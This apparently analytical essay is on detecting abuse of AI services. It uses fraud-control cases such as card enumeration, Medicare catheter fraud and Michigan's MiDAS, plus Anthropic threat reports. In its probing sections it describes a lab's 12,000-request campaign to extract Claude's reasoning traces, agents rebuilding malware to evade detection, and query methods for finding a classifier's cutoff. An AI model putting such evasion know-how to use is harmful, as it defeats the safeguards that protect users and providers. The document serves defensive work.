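Anthropic now asks some Claude users for a government identity document and a selfie. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* quotes Anthropic as saying that users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance purposes. A check can therefore follow from what a user wants to do as well as from suspicious activity.

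Suppose a provider gets a million new accounts, organized adversaries control 10,000 of them, and 5% of honest users who are asked for identification can't or won't give it. If the provider asks everyone, it loses 49,500 honest users. If it asks only accounts that a detector has flagged, and the detector flags half of the adversaries' accounts and 2% of the honest ones, it asks 19,800 honest users and loses 990. That is one-fiftieth as many, but 5,000 of the adversaries' accounts are never checked. That number is likely to grow, because adversaries can change their behavior to avoid being flagged.

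That may be acceptable for spam, where the provider will have other chances to catch an account before it does much damage, but it is harder to accept for capabilities that could do serious harm in a single session. For those, the provider can check everyone who asks for access. If 10,000 honest users asked, the same 5% failure rate would exclude 500 of them, but no account could get in simply by looking ordinary.

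There is little public evidence of how well such checks work on AI services. In one of the biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the operator of a banned platform returned within days and was using subscriptions registered to new identities within weeks. Anthropic does not say whether those subscriptions required a document check, so the case shows only that new names were easy to obtain. The benefit fraud record suggests that a photo check would stop many people who rely on bought data. It would probably be less effective against groups that can pay real people to pass it.

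### Toxin research and trusted access

The danger of some requests depends on who is asking and why, and the text may reveal neither. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes two researchers who used Claude for work on toxins. One built an atlas of peptides (short chains of amino acids) from animal venoms, then a system for generating and optimizing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that could paralyze, derived from export-controlled toxins. The other researcher redesigned a range of toxins by computer for a national research program, also with mostly medical aims. This researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague.

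Anthropic's biological misuse classifier did little to stop either project because it is designed to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were specialists working on new compounds. A stricter classifier would also have blocked drug research that looks the same. Anthropic concluded that in highly technical areas like this, a classifier can't reliably identify intent and so "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now believes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted user programs, in which a provider vets people or institutions before giving them access that it withholds from everyone else.

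The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Even after looking at the accounts as a whole, Anthropic's investigators did not claim that the researchers meant any harm. They banned the accounts because the researchers were using Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. If trained investigators with access to the conversations could not determine intent, a classifier that sees much less is unlikely to.

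It's less clear that trusted access solves the problem. Knowing who the users are lets a provider ask what a project is for, confirm that their institution knows about it, and notice if their requests stray from what they described. But a sincere scientist can be wrong about the purpose of the work. Anthropic itself gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. They could have passed an identity check and answered honestly about their intentions. A trusted access program therefore has to judge institutions as well as individuals, which is slower and more political. Approved accounts can also end up in someone else's hands, as with the Medicare suppliers, so approval should expire and the provider should keep monitoring after granting it.

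The evidence is better for limiting what unapproved users can do. Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked that subject on the stronger models, so the researcher did all of the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among the weakest available. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but its estimate fits the logic of trusted access, which is to limit unvetted users to models that can do less damage.

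### The cost to honest users

The states never found out exactly how many honest people their identity checks excluded. Colorado's weekly payouts averaged $176 million before the state widely deployed ID.me in April 2021, and then fell by nearly 40%. CPR News' *Unemployment payouts have dropped 40 percent* (2021) reported that it was unclear how much of the drop was prevented fraud and how much was legitimate claimants struggling with the technology. By June, Colorado had sent about 2.1 million claims to ID.me, according to Axios, and only 12.7% had been verified. Arizona reported that fewer than 1% of the holders of some 43,000 frozen bank accounts had passed. Some of the rest may have been honest people who missed the message, lacked a suitable phone or gave up.

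Identity checks are harder for some honest users than for others. NELP (2023), a group that advocates for workers, argued that they favor applicants who are well paid, highly educated, white, fluent in English and not disabled. It also pointed out that states had often adopted the systems hastily, without considering how they might affect access. An AI provider could estimate the problem by contacting a random sample of the users who fail or abandon its check and verifying them another way. Arizona told claimants who couldn't use ID.me to contact the department for another method, and a provider that requires a selfie should offer an alternative too.

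The order of the steps also affects whether people can challenge a mistake. The Labor Department required states to accept an application before verifying identity, so that anyone rejected would have a decision to appeal. Route Fifty's *Some States May Be Barring the Door to Unemployment Benefits* (2023) reported that some states nevertheless made people prove their identity before applying. Someone who fails an AI provider's check during sign-up may likewise have no account and no decision to appeal. Letting people open a limited account first avoids this, and also lets the provider judge them partly by how they use it.

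Identity checks also reduce privacy, even for people who pass. Anthropic's *Identity verification* says that Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them or use them to train models. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* notes that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy lists facial geometry templates among the data it may collect, and that some users worry about leaks from Persona. People can't replace their face after a leak as they would a password. They may also have good reasons to keep their name separate from questions about their health or their government.

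Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than losing unemployment benefits, and a rejected user can often try another provider. Rejection from a trusted-access program can matter more, because the most capable models may have no close substitute. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If a program refused everyone at such institutions, most of the projects it turned away would be harmless. A blanket refusal may still be right for work on dangerous pathogens, where one mistake could be catastrophic, but it would be hard to justify for chemistry homework or statistics.

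## Recognize test runs before the main attack

An organized adversary that gets past the sign-up check still doesn't know what the detector will block, so many groups run trial attempts to find out. These attempts leave records, and a monitoring team that recognizes them may have time to prepare for the main attack.

### Card testing

A criminal with a list of stolen or guessed card numbers doesn't know which ones work. Banks will have canceled some of the cards, and some entries may lack an expiration date or security code. Criminals sort the list by making small or automated charges and keeping the cards whose charges go through. In the automated version, which Visa calls enumeration, software submits online payments with different combinations of details until it guesses a card's full number, expiration date or security code.

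Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) estimates that enumeration, the testing of guessed card details, led to about $1.1 billion of later fraud in one year. Between July and December 2024, Visa saw hundreds of millions of suspected test transactions, 22% more than in the previous six months. These involved only 8% more card numbers, so criminals were making about 13% more attempts per card number. The figures don't show whether the details had become harder to guess or attempts had become cheaper.

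According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), losses from enumeration in the second half of 2025 were 16% lower than a year earlier, even though Visa blocked 13% more separate attacks. Visa attributes most of the drop to its own blocking. The fall in losses is better evidence for this than the number of blocked attacks, which would also rise if criminals attacked more often.

Some of the losses may not have happened yet, though. Visa's *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) analyzed card data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the accounts to enumeration attacks at least 12 months earlier. Marketplaces sometimes release data in bulk to attract customers, so the delay may have been longer for these accounts than for most. Even so, criminals may not use some of the cards they tested in late 2025 until 2027.

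Visa also found that criminals spread their tests across merchants around the world. Suppose each merchant's software raises an alarm at ten failed payments an hour, and a group sends three test payments an hour to each of 2,000 merchants. The group can then run 6,000 tests an hour without setting off an alarm. Visa can detect this because all the payments cross its network. An AI provider can likewise detect tests spread across many of its own accounts, but if a group spreads them across several providers, each provider sees only its own share, as each merchant does.

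### The catheter case

Officials at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told GAO about suppliers that billed for urinary catheters to test the payment process and then increased the number and value of their false claims.

*Stopping The Catheter Fraud Scheme* (2024), from the National Health Care Anti-Fraud Association (NHCAA), calls the method "Ownership Change, Test & Spike". Fraudsters bought seven legitimate equipment companies, much as the group in the last section bought enrolled suppliers. They confirmed that they could bill Medicare and get paid before they raised the volume. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, reported one health care group's finding that the companies involved had gone from billing for 14 patients to nearly 406,000 in two years. Fraud experts said catheters appealed to scammers because claims for cheap products can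 escape some of the scrutiny that expensive ones get.

CMS reported that it stopped over 99% of the payments before they went out, a total of more than $4.2 billion as of July 2024. If the percentage refers to dollars, the suppliers received no more than about $43 million. CMS also expelled 15 suppliers from Medicare. In a case study, CMS says that it replaced hundreds of thousands of patients' Medicare numbers and that legitimate suppliers were unaffected. The last claim is important, but it is CMS's assessment of its own work.

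The suppliers learned from the test claims that Medicare would pay a small bill, but they learned very little about how it would react to claims for 400,000 patients. A detector that responds to volume is hard to probe with small attempts, because an adversary has to get close to the detector's limit to find it.

None of these accounts shows that CMS recognized the first claims as tests. CMS may have reacted only to the later growth, and still had time to act because Medicare checks claims before it pays them. The NHCAA article argues that earlier detection could have avoided much of an estimated $2 billion in exposure, though it also promotes AI and data platforms for that purpose. A change of owner followed by a few small claims is a weak signal by itself, because an honest buyer would probably also test the billing first.

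### Old methods come back

Researchers at the travel company Booking.com write that fraudsters gradually shift from attacks that fail to attacks that succeed, but occasionally retry old attempts to test whether the system still catches them (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*). The researchers offer this as industry experience and don't say how often it happens.

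A recent example may come from Medicare. Milliman, an actuarial firm, noticed that payments for one type of curved-tip catheter rose significantly in the third quarter of 2025, out of line with past trends. Someone could be retrying the catheter scheme, but the increase doesn't prove fraud.

A rule that has caught nothing for months may still be useful. If a team deletes it, the next group to retry the old method may get through and learn that it works again. Even a few attempts at a method the team blocked a year ago deserve attention, since they may come from a group testing whether the block still works.

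### How many answers does an adversary need?

Lowd and Meek model probing mathematically. Their adversary starts with one item that the classifier blocks and one that it allows. It can submit any other item, and each time it learns only whether the classifier blocks it. Its goal is to find an allowed item that is nearly as useful as the one it wanted to send, which doesn't require mapping the whole boundary between blocked and allowed items. Lowd and Meek ask how many queries this takes, and whether that number stays manageable as the classifier uses more features.

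Suppose that a payment system declines everything above a fixed cutoff, which lies somewhere between $0 and $10,000. The adversary tries $5,000. If the payment goes through, the cutoff must be higher, so it tries $7,500 next. If the payment fails, it tries $2,500. Each answer halves the range in which the cutoff can lie, so after n answers the range is:

$10,000 ÷ 2ⁿ

After ten answers it is $10,000 ÷ 1,024, or $9.77. Keeping the cutoff secret has cost the adversary ten tries.

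Lowd and Meek's method for linear classifiers with continuous features, such as amounts, uses a similar search for each feature, so twenty features would still take only roughly 200 answers at the same precision.

Spam filters were harder, because a word is either in an email or not, so there is no range to halve. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and ran their search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000. Background knowledge helped a lot. Against one filter, choosing from the 1,000 most common words instead of a 23,000-word dictionary cut the median from 261,000 to 25,000. About 16% of searches against one filter and 28% against the other failed at the first step, because none of the changes allowed there affected the filter's decision. But Lowd and Meek had not designed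 the method to save queries, and they expected that an adversary who knew the field could manage with far fewer queries.

**Delayed answers.** An approved payment doesn't always mean that the adversary is safe, since investigators may look at it later and block the card. Suppose that the real answer takes two weeks. Ten tests, one after another, would then take 20 weeks. A group can save time by running several tests at once, but it then needs more of them:

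| Tests at once | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 weeks |

If every test uses up a $20 card, the slowest search costs $200 and the fastest almost $20,000. Delay therefore makes the adversary choose between saving time and saving money. It works especially well when the operator also changes the cutoff. If the cutoff moves every month, the 20-week search is out of date before it ends.

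*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes further obstacles for card fraudsters. Automatic checks limit how often a criminal can use each card, and the detector may use facts the criminal can't see, such as the recent number of frauds at a payment terminal. A criminal with unlimited cards could get around much of this, but nobody knows how many cards a realistic attack would need.

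**Random answers.** Suppose the system gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The chance that all ten answers are right is only 35%. But the adversary can run each test five times and go with the majority, which finds the right range about 92% of the time. The search then takes 50 tests instead of ten, but the system also declines one in ten honest payments.

The operator could randomize its decisions only for amounts within, say, $250 of the cutoff. This would spare most customers, but the adversary could usually still find roughly where the cutoff is in four or five tries and then stay safely below that range. *Classifier Evasion*, a 2010 paper by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, listed as an open problem whether random answers provably force an adversary to make more queries.

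A system can make test runs less useful by revealing less in its answers. If it replied "received" to every payment, the adversary would learn nothing about the cutoff from the replies, however many tests it ran, and would have to wait to see whether the goods or money arrived. A plain "declined" reveals more, but not whether the problem was the amount, the merchant or the card. Showing the score itself is the worst choice. Nelson and colleagues point out that for a linear detector with D features, D + 1 scores are enough to work out the whole formula. In the payment example, if the score rises in a straight line with the amount, two scores would replace ten yes-or-no answers and give the exact cutoff.

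### Twelve thousand requests to Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a test run against Claude. A laboratory wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning traces, the text Claude writes to work through a problem before answering. It sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to get Claude to reveal these traces. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the techniques that had worked.

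The laboratory's search differed from the search for the payment cutoff. Each request tried a new idea, so it could learn little from a failure about whether the next would work, and it made up for this by trying a great many. It could also see immediately which requests had succeeded, because the result was in Claude's answer, whereas a card fraudster may have to wait weeks to learn whether a card still works.

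An AI provider can delay a ban, but delaying its answers by two weeks would lose it customers. It can instead make the answers an attacker gets less valuable. For example, Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training.

An alarm based on volume would probably have missed the test. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and the test's twelve thousand requests are 0.4% of that. The variety of the requests and their high failure rate were much more unusual than the number of requests.

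Anthropic doesn't report how long the laboratory waited between the test and the campaign, or whether anyone noticed the test, so it's unclear how much warning the provider could have had. But the provider's records contained the successful test requests, which revealed the gaps the laboratory was about to exploit. A team that finds such a test early can close those gaps before the campaign begins, even if it never learns who ran the test.

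Adversaries can also use software to automate the cycle of testing and changing their tools. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concludes that, at least in theory, such a group could get around detections faster than defenders can write them.

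AI providers have an advantage over makers of security products because a misuse classifier normally runs on the provider's servers, where every test against it leaves a record. A group that can install a security product on its own computers may be able to test against it without the maker noticing. Attackers may still practice elsewhere before testing against the classifier. Lunghi and colleagues describe how an attacker can build a substitute that behaves like the target and try out attacks on it, although building the substitute usually requires queries to the target.

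### What to look for

The clearest sign of probing is a burst of varied failures, followed by a rise in the volume of whatever succeeded. On an AI service, the burst might be a high share of blocked requests that differ in form but seem to have the same aim, and the rise would be many requests resembling the few that got through. Either pattern is fairly common by itself, but the connection between them suggests a test.

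A group may make only a few attempts from each account, so the team should also count failures across accounts that share an internet address or payment details. Tax and colleagues recommend grouping such cases into one investigation, which saves investigators time and gives them more context.

The team also has to decide how long to remember a test. Some criminals add stolen cards to a phone's digital wallet and then spend from it. In 2024, Visa found that this kind of fraud fell by 29% in the first seven days after a card was added, which it saw as a sign that criminals were waiting a week or more to spend. Visa suggests that banks treat the first purchase from such a wallet as suspicious, however long ago the owner set it up. An AI provider could likewise apply stricter limits to an account's first burst of heavy use, even if the account is old.

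The 30-day logs described earlier would already be deleted if the main attack came two months after the test. A provider could keep a short summary of each suspected test for longer, recording the type of request and the account's connections but not the conversation. The provider probably doesn't need to keep these summaries for years. A stolen card can stay valid for a long time, but a technique for getting past a classifier may stop working at the next update, so the adversary has a reason to use it soon.

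### Innocent users who look like testers

A developer whose harmless request keeps getting blocked will keep rewording it. When one version works, the developer may put it into a product that sends it thousands of times a day, producing a burst of varied failures followed by a rise in volume. A new medical supplier that bills for a few patients and then grows looks much the same at first.

The provider can also cause the pattern. Tax and colleagues warn that changes to a platform can produce sudden spikes of harmless but unusual behavior. If a classifier update starts blocking ordinary chemistry questions, thousands of students may begin rephrasing them on the same day. Fraudsters tend to change their behavior more gradually, so a jump that coincides with a release is more likely to be caused by the release. Timing is less helpful when the provider releases a change to a small share of users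 first, because the effect then builds gradually too.

For these reasons, a burst of failures usually justifies a closer look rather than a ban. Suppose 1,000 accounts show a burst in a month, and 100 of them belong to adversaries. Banning all 1,000 would shut out 900 honest users. Suppose also that 80 of the adversaries' accounts then repeat a successful request in bulk, but only 45 of the honest ones do. Waiting for that second sign reduces the wrongful bans from 900 to 45, although 20 of the adversaries' accounts escape and the other 80 have already started the attack. A temporary cap on how fast the 1,000 accounts can increase their use would limit the damage in the meantime. As with identity checks, waiting isn't acceptable where a single success could do serious harm, so the provider has to block those requests at once.

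Visa has a similar safeguard for merchants and cardholders. Before it blocks a suspected enumeration attack, it reviews the likely effect on legitimate activity.

Security researchers are the hardest group to tell apart from adversaries, because they also probe on purpose. A researcher who measures how well a model resists misuse may send thousands of varied harmful requests and record which ones work, just as the laboratory did. The two usually differ in what they do afterwards, when the researcher reports the weakness and the adversary exploits it. Providers can make researchers easier to identify with a form of the trusted access described earlier, in which researchers register their accounts and describe a test before they run it.

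Providers should still monitor registered researchers, as they would other trusted users, and ask about any bulk requests that continue after the test is supposed to have ended. One intruder in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the intruder had broken into and extorted.

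## Set thresholds, decide what to reveal and keep the detector current

Most signs of abuse, including bursts of failed requests, also appear in honest accounts, so a monitoring team has to choose how much evidence it needs before acting against an account. This choice is harder than one would expect from the detector's accuracy, because malicious accounts are rare.

### When misuse is rare

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones. That produces 900 correct flags and 9,999 false positives, so the share of flags that are correct is:

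900 ÷ (900 + 9,999) = 8.3%

If adversaries adapt and the catch rate halves, the detector produces 450 correct flags and the same 9,999 false positives, so only 4.3% of flags are correct. The total number of flags falls by just 4%, from 10,899 to 10,449. A team that tracks only the total could easily miss that its detector now catches half as much.

Banning every flagged account automatically would shut out 11 honest users for each malicious one, or 22 after the adversaries adapt. Human review helps, but some bans will still be wrong. Before the adversaries adapt, reviewers who confirm 90% of the flagged malicious accounts and clear 95% of the honest ones would ban 810 malicious users and 500 honest ones, an error rate of 38% among the bans. At 15 minutes per account, the review would take about 2,700 hours.

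The team could set a second, higher threshold for automatic action. If it caught 40% of the malicious accounts and flagged 0.001% of the honest ones, it would flag 400 malicious accounts and 100 honest ones, so 80% of its flags would be correct. The provider could suspend those 500 accounts at once and send the remaining flagged accounts to reviewers. The suspensions should be easy to reverse, since 100 of them would be mistakes.

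These results depend heavily on how common abuse is. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) gives fraud rates of 1.84% of transactions in a payment company's dataset and 0.004% in a bank's. With the error rates above, 94% of a detector's flags would be correct on the first dataset and 3.5% on the second. A vendor's results for a detector on one service are therefore a poor guide to how many of the users it flags on another would be honest.

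False positives also add up when a provider runs several classifiers. If ten classifiers each flagged a different 0.1% of honest accounts, together they would flag almost 100,000 accounts. The team should therefore set a limit on false positives for the whole system as well as for each classifier.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, in many cases without any person looking at the evidence. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the official count of the errors. The agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed:

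| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The higher error rate of 93% that the Associated Press (2017) reported covers an earlier batch of more than 20,000 computer-only cases.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but they hadn't intended to commit fraud. The software had often found a real overpayment and then treated it as dishonesty. An AI provider can make the same mistake if a classifier correctly recognizes code for breaking into a computer and the provider assumes the user is a criminal, when they may be testing their own company's security.

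Cases that an investigator had handled were wrong about half as often, but their 44% error rate was still very high. The agency may have sent investigators different kinds of cases, so the table doesn't show how much difference the investigators made. Investigators who start from an automated accusation may be inclined to accept it. A provider could test its own reviewers for this by mixing some unflagged accounts into their queue without telling them which are which.

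Michigan stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and two years later the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action alleged that the state had violated due process by seizing people's property without giving them a fair chance to answer the accusation. The state announced a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022). The case had about 3,000 plaintiffs, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The court gave its final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended.

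### California's frozen claims

California made the mistake of stopping payments before checking claimants' identities. In late 2020, its Employment Development Department had nearly 10 million claims screened for fraud and suspended 1.4 million of them, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2021), which found the criteria unclear. The department then told 1.1 million of these claimants to verify their identities.

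*California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022) reports that the department stopped payment on the 1.1 million claims without telling the workers beforehand. More than 600,000 of the claims turned out to be legitimate, so at least 55% of the flags were wrong. Those workers got their accounts unfrozen only after weeks of missed payments.

An earlier count shows why a team shouldn't assume that people who don't respond are guilty. Pacific Coast Business Times reported that about 409,000 people had verified their identities so far, while some 454,000 had never opened the email asking them to. If the department had stopped counting then, it would have missed roughly 190,000 people who later proved that their claims were legitimate. The Legislative Analyst's Office similarly criticized the department's $1.3 billion estimate of fraud in the regular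 state program, because the estimate counted a claim as fraudulent if the worker didn't confirm their identity. Many of those workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply.

California EDD estimates that its new safeguards blocked $125 billion in attempted fraud during the pandemic. This is the department's own estimate, and it covers all the safeguards, including identity checks on new claims, not just the freeze. Even if the freeze prevented a lot of fraud, the department could have reduced the harm it caused by messaging people that day and giving them a quick way to respond. A same-day message would not have given fraudsters time to withdraw the money, as a week's warning would have.

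### What appeals can and can't show

A low appeal rate is poor evidence that decisions are correct. The Michigan agency counted 4,955 fraud cases that people had resolved through appeals, or about 7% of the total. When it reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. In California, the department disqualified 3.4 million workers for not mailing in documents at a time when it couldn't process its mail. Only about 200,000 appealed, and 78% of them won.

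The same caution applies to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. Bans fell to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, then rose to 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. Appeals stayed between about 3% and 5% of bans throughout. The share of appeals that succeeded was 4.2% in late 2024 and 3.3% in late 2025, but rose to 10.6% in the first half of 2026.

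The rise could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, that its reviewers had become more lenient, or that it was banning different kinds of accounts. The 42,000 successful appeals amount to 0.4% of the bans, which is roughly the minimum share that were wrong. The maximum can't be determined from these figures. Anthropic could estimate the true share by reviewing a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. Michigan eventually did a similar review of all its cases.

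Figures from other services aren't directly comparable. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the EU overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested, but those decisions involved removed posts as well as suspended accounts. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says the company records warnings in the same category as suspensions, so its count of suspensions includes people who never lost access.

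### Why insurers score claims

Insurers also have to decide which suspicious cases are worth investigating. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, worked out the best policy for a large European car insurer. An audit cost €280, the average claim was €1,284, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent. Auditing a random claim would therefore save €103 on average, which is 8% of €1,284, and cost €280. An audit pays for itself only if the probability of fraud is above:

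€280 ÷ €1,284 = 22%

Scoring helps the insurer find these claims. Dionne and colleagues identified 13 red flags, such as falsified documents, changes to the original claim and pressure for a quick settlement. They ranked all 8,192 possible combinations of present and absent flags by how much more common each was among fraudulent claims than among honest ones. They proved that the insurer should audit every claim above a certain point in the ranking and pay the others without an audit.

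For this insurer, the threshold was the point where a combination was about 3.2 times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones. The insurer would audit 67% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones, and would find fraud in 58% of its audits. On 500,000 claims, it would save €21 million after paying for the audits, or 41% of what fraud was costing it.

An AI provider should expect a much lower success rate, because fraud was 800 times as common among these claims as malicious accounts are in the example above. The model also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, but reviewers of AI accounts often can't determine what a user intended.

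The best threshold also differs between groups. Policyholders who had no cover for damage to their own cars committed more fraud, and under the model, about 16% of their claims would be audited, compared with 6% for other policyholders. This saves money, but honest people in the first group face more investigations because of what others did. An AI provider that set a lower threshold for users in certain countries would create the same unfairness. It might also gain little, since Tax and colleagues point out that fraudsters can use a VPN to appear to be somewhere else.

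### Audits as a deterrent

So far, the calculation counts only the money that audits save directly. Audits can also discourage people from filing false claims in the first place. In the model, people differ in how much their conscience bothers them about fraud. If we ignore their dislike of risk, someone files a false claim when:

(1 − Q) × t − Q × B > m

Here Q is the chance that the insurer audits a false claim, t is the payout, B is the fine for getting caught, and m is the amount it would take to overcome the person's scruples. Suppose there is no fine, the payout is €1,284 and m is €500. If the insurer audits half of all false claims, the expected gain is €642, which is more than m, so the person cheats. If it audits 67%, the expected gain falls to €424 and the person stays honest.

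Because of this effect, the insurer should audit some claims even when it expects to lose money on them. Auditing a claim with a 15% chance of fraud saves €193 on average and costs €280, but the €87 loss may be worthwhile if such audits prevent enough other fraud. Once someone has filed the claim, though, the insurer will be tempted to skip the audit because it's too late to deter that person. Dionne and colleagues conclude that the insurer has to commit to the policy and shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit center.

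They also advise against paying investigators the same bonus for every fraud they catch, because investigators would then concentrate on the groups where fraud is easiest to find. An AI provider that judged its team by the number of bans would have a similar problem, because banning a thousand crude spam accounts would look better than spending a month on one careful group.

Deterrence is weaker against organized adversaries. In the model, if there is no fine, only guaranteed detection deters someone without scruples. A banned user loses the price of the account, but that may be only a few cents. Audits are therefore more likely to deter someone who occasionally misuses an account in their own name than a reseller with thousands of disposable ones.

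### Keeping some audits random

Earlier theorists had concluded that insurers should choose which claims to audit at random, but real insurers tended to audit every claim with certain red flags. Dionne and colleagues showed that the two approaches can be equivalent. If claimants can't fully control which red flags their claims raise, they can't tell whether a particular claim will be audited, so a fixed rule looks random to them.

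A group that probes the detector may eventually learn which combinations are safe. The researchers left this kind of learning for future work, but adding some random audits is a sensible precaution because then no combination is completely safe.

Random audits are also more likely to find a large group than a small one. Suppose a provider reviews a random 0.1% of unflagged accounts each month, which would be about 10,000 reviews in the earlier example. A person with one account has a 0.1% chance of being reviewed each month. If a group keeps 500 accounts running, the provider has a 39% chance of reviewing at least one of them in a month and a 95% chance in six months. The reviewer still has to recognize the misuse, and the extra reviews would almost double the team's workload.

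### What to tell the user

Audits deter people only if they know that audits happen. Dionne and colleagues considered people who don't know an insurer's audit rate and judge it from what they hear about other claims. Even then, fraud falls as the insurer audits more. An AI provider can announce that it reviews accounts at random, and publish how many it bans, without revealing its detection rules.

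It's harder to decide what to tell a user the detector has just flagged. A visible refusal prevents the harm at once and lets an honest user rephrase the question or complain, but an adversary also learns immediately that this version of the request failed.

With a silent flag, the provider watches the account more closely without interrupting service. The adversary learns nothing, and an honest user loses some privacy but keeps the service. However, any harmful work also continues, so a silent flag suits cases where the evidence is weak or the misuse does damage only in bulk.

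A delayed ban makes it harder for a group to work out how it was detected, and gives investigators time to look for its other accounts. Suppose 50 flagged accounts each collect 200 answers a day, worth 5 cents each to someone training a rival model. Waiting a week gives the group another 70,000 answers, worth $3,500. The delay may be justified if it exposes the rest of the operation, but it would be indefensible if the group were using the accounts to break into a hospital's network.

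The provider can also refuse the dangerous requests immediately and delay banning the group's accounts. The group then learns something about the classifier, but not what the provider knows about those accounts.

The case against secrecy is that accused people may know something that clears them, but they can't offer it if they don't know what they are accused of. The Michigan agency noted that appeal hearings often brought out facts it hadn't had before. In the US, the constitutional right to due process protects people from governments rather than private companies, but the practical argument applies to both.

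Providers don't promise users a full explanation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may notify" users of the details and reasons when it acts against them, and they can appeal by email. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists general reasons for bans, such as repeated violations or signing up from an unsupported location, and offers an appeal form. Anthropic also lets many banned users log in to export their data, which makes a mistaken ban less damaging. No AI Lockout, a users' campaign, wants every appeal to get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back."

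Independent review is difficult if the reviewer can't see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and online platforms. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of account suspension cases the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content the centre needed to review the decision.

Keeping a simple rule secret may only delay an adversary, as the search for the payment cutoff showed, while an honest user may never find out what went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to tell banned users which policy they allegedly broke and roughly when, but not which signals the detector used or where the threshold lies. Appeals should be reviewed by someone who wasn't involved in the ban and can see all the evidence.

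Secretly giving flagged users worse answers is much harder to justify. An honest student who gets deliberately vague or wrong answers about chemistry won't know to appeal. If the practice became known, other users would have reason to doubt the answers they get.

### Telling adversarial drift from natural drift

A good threshold can stop working when behavior changes. Adversarial drift lowers the catch rate, as in the earlier example, where it fell from 90% to 45%. Natural drift comes from honest users, many of whom might start asking about computer security in the week after a famous hack.

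Suppose the burst of interest doubles the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The detector now produces 20,898 flags, of which 900 (4.3%) are correct. That is the same percentage as after the adversaries adapted, but the number of flags has nearly doubled instead of falling slightly. The team needs both the percentage and the number of flags to choose a remedy. Raising the threshold would reduce the false positives from curious users, but if adversaries had adapted, the detector would miss even more of them.

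The provider's own changes can also change which adversaries reach a detector. Tax and colleagues give the example of an online shop that improves its fraud check at login. The fraudsters who still reach the payment page then differ from those in the payment detector's training data. A stricter sign-up check at an AI provider could have the same effect on its misuse classifiers.

Adversarial drift can reverse the meaning of a signal. Suppose a red flag appears in 30% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones. If 80% of fraudsters learn to avoid it, it appears in 6% of fraudulent claims and is barely useful. If 90% learn to avoid it, it appears in only 3%, and a claim with the red flag is more likely to be honest than one without it. Dionne and colleagues found that scoring can still work when fraudsters hide some red flags, but the insurer has to recalculate the scores to account for this.

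The usual response to a new method is to retrain the model on new cases. Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have enough computing power to do this daily. Investigators can write a rule that blocks the new method until the model learns to recognize it.

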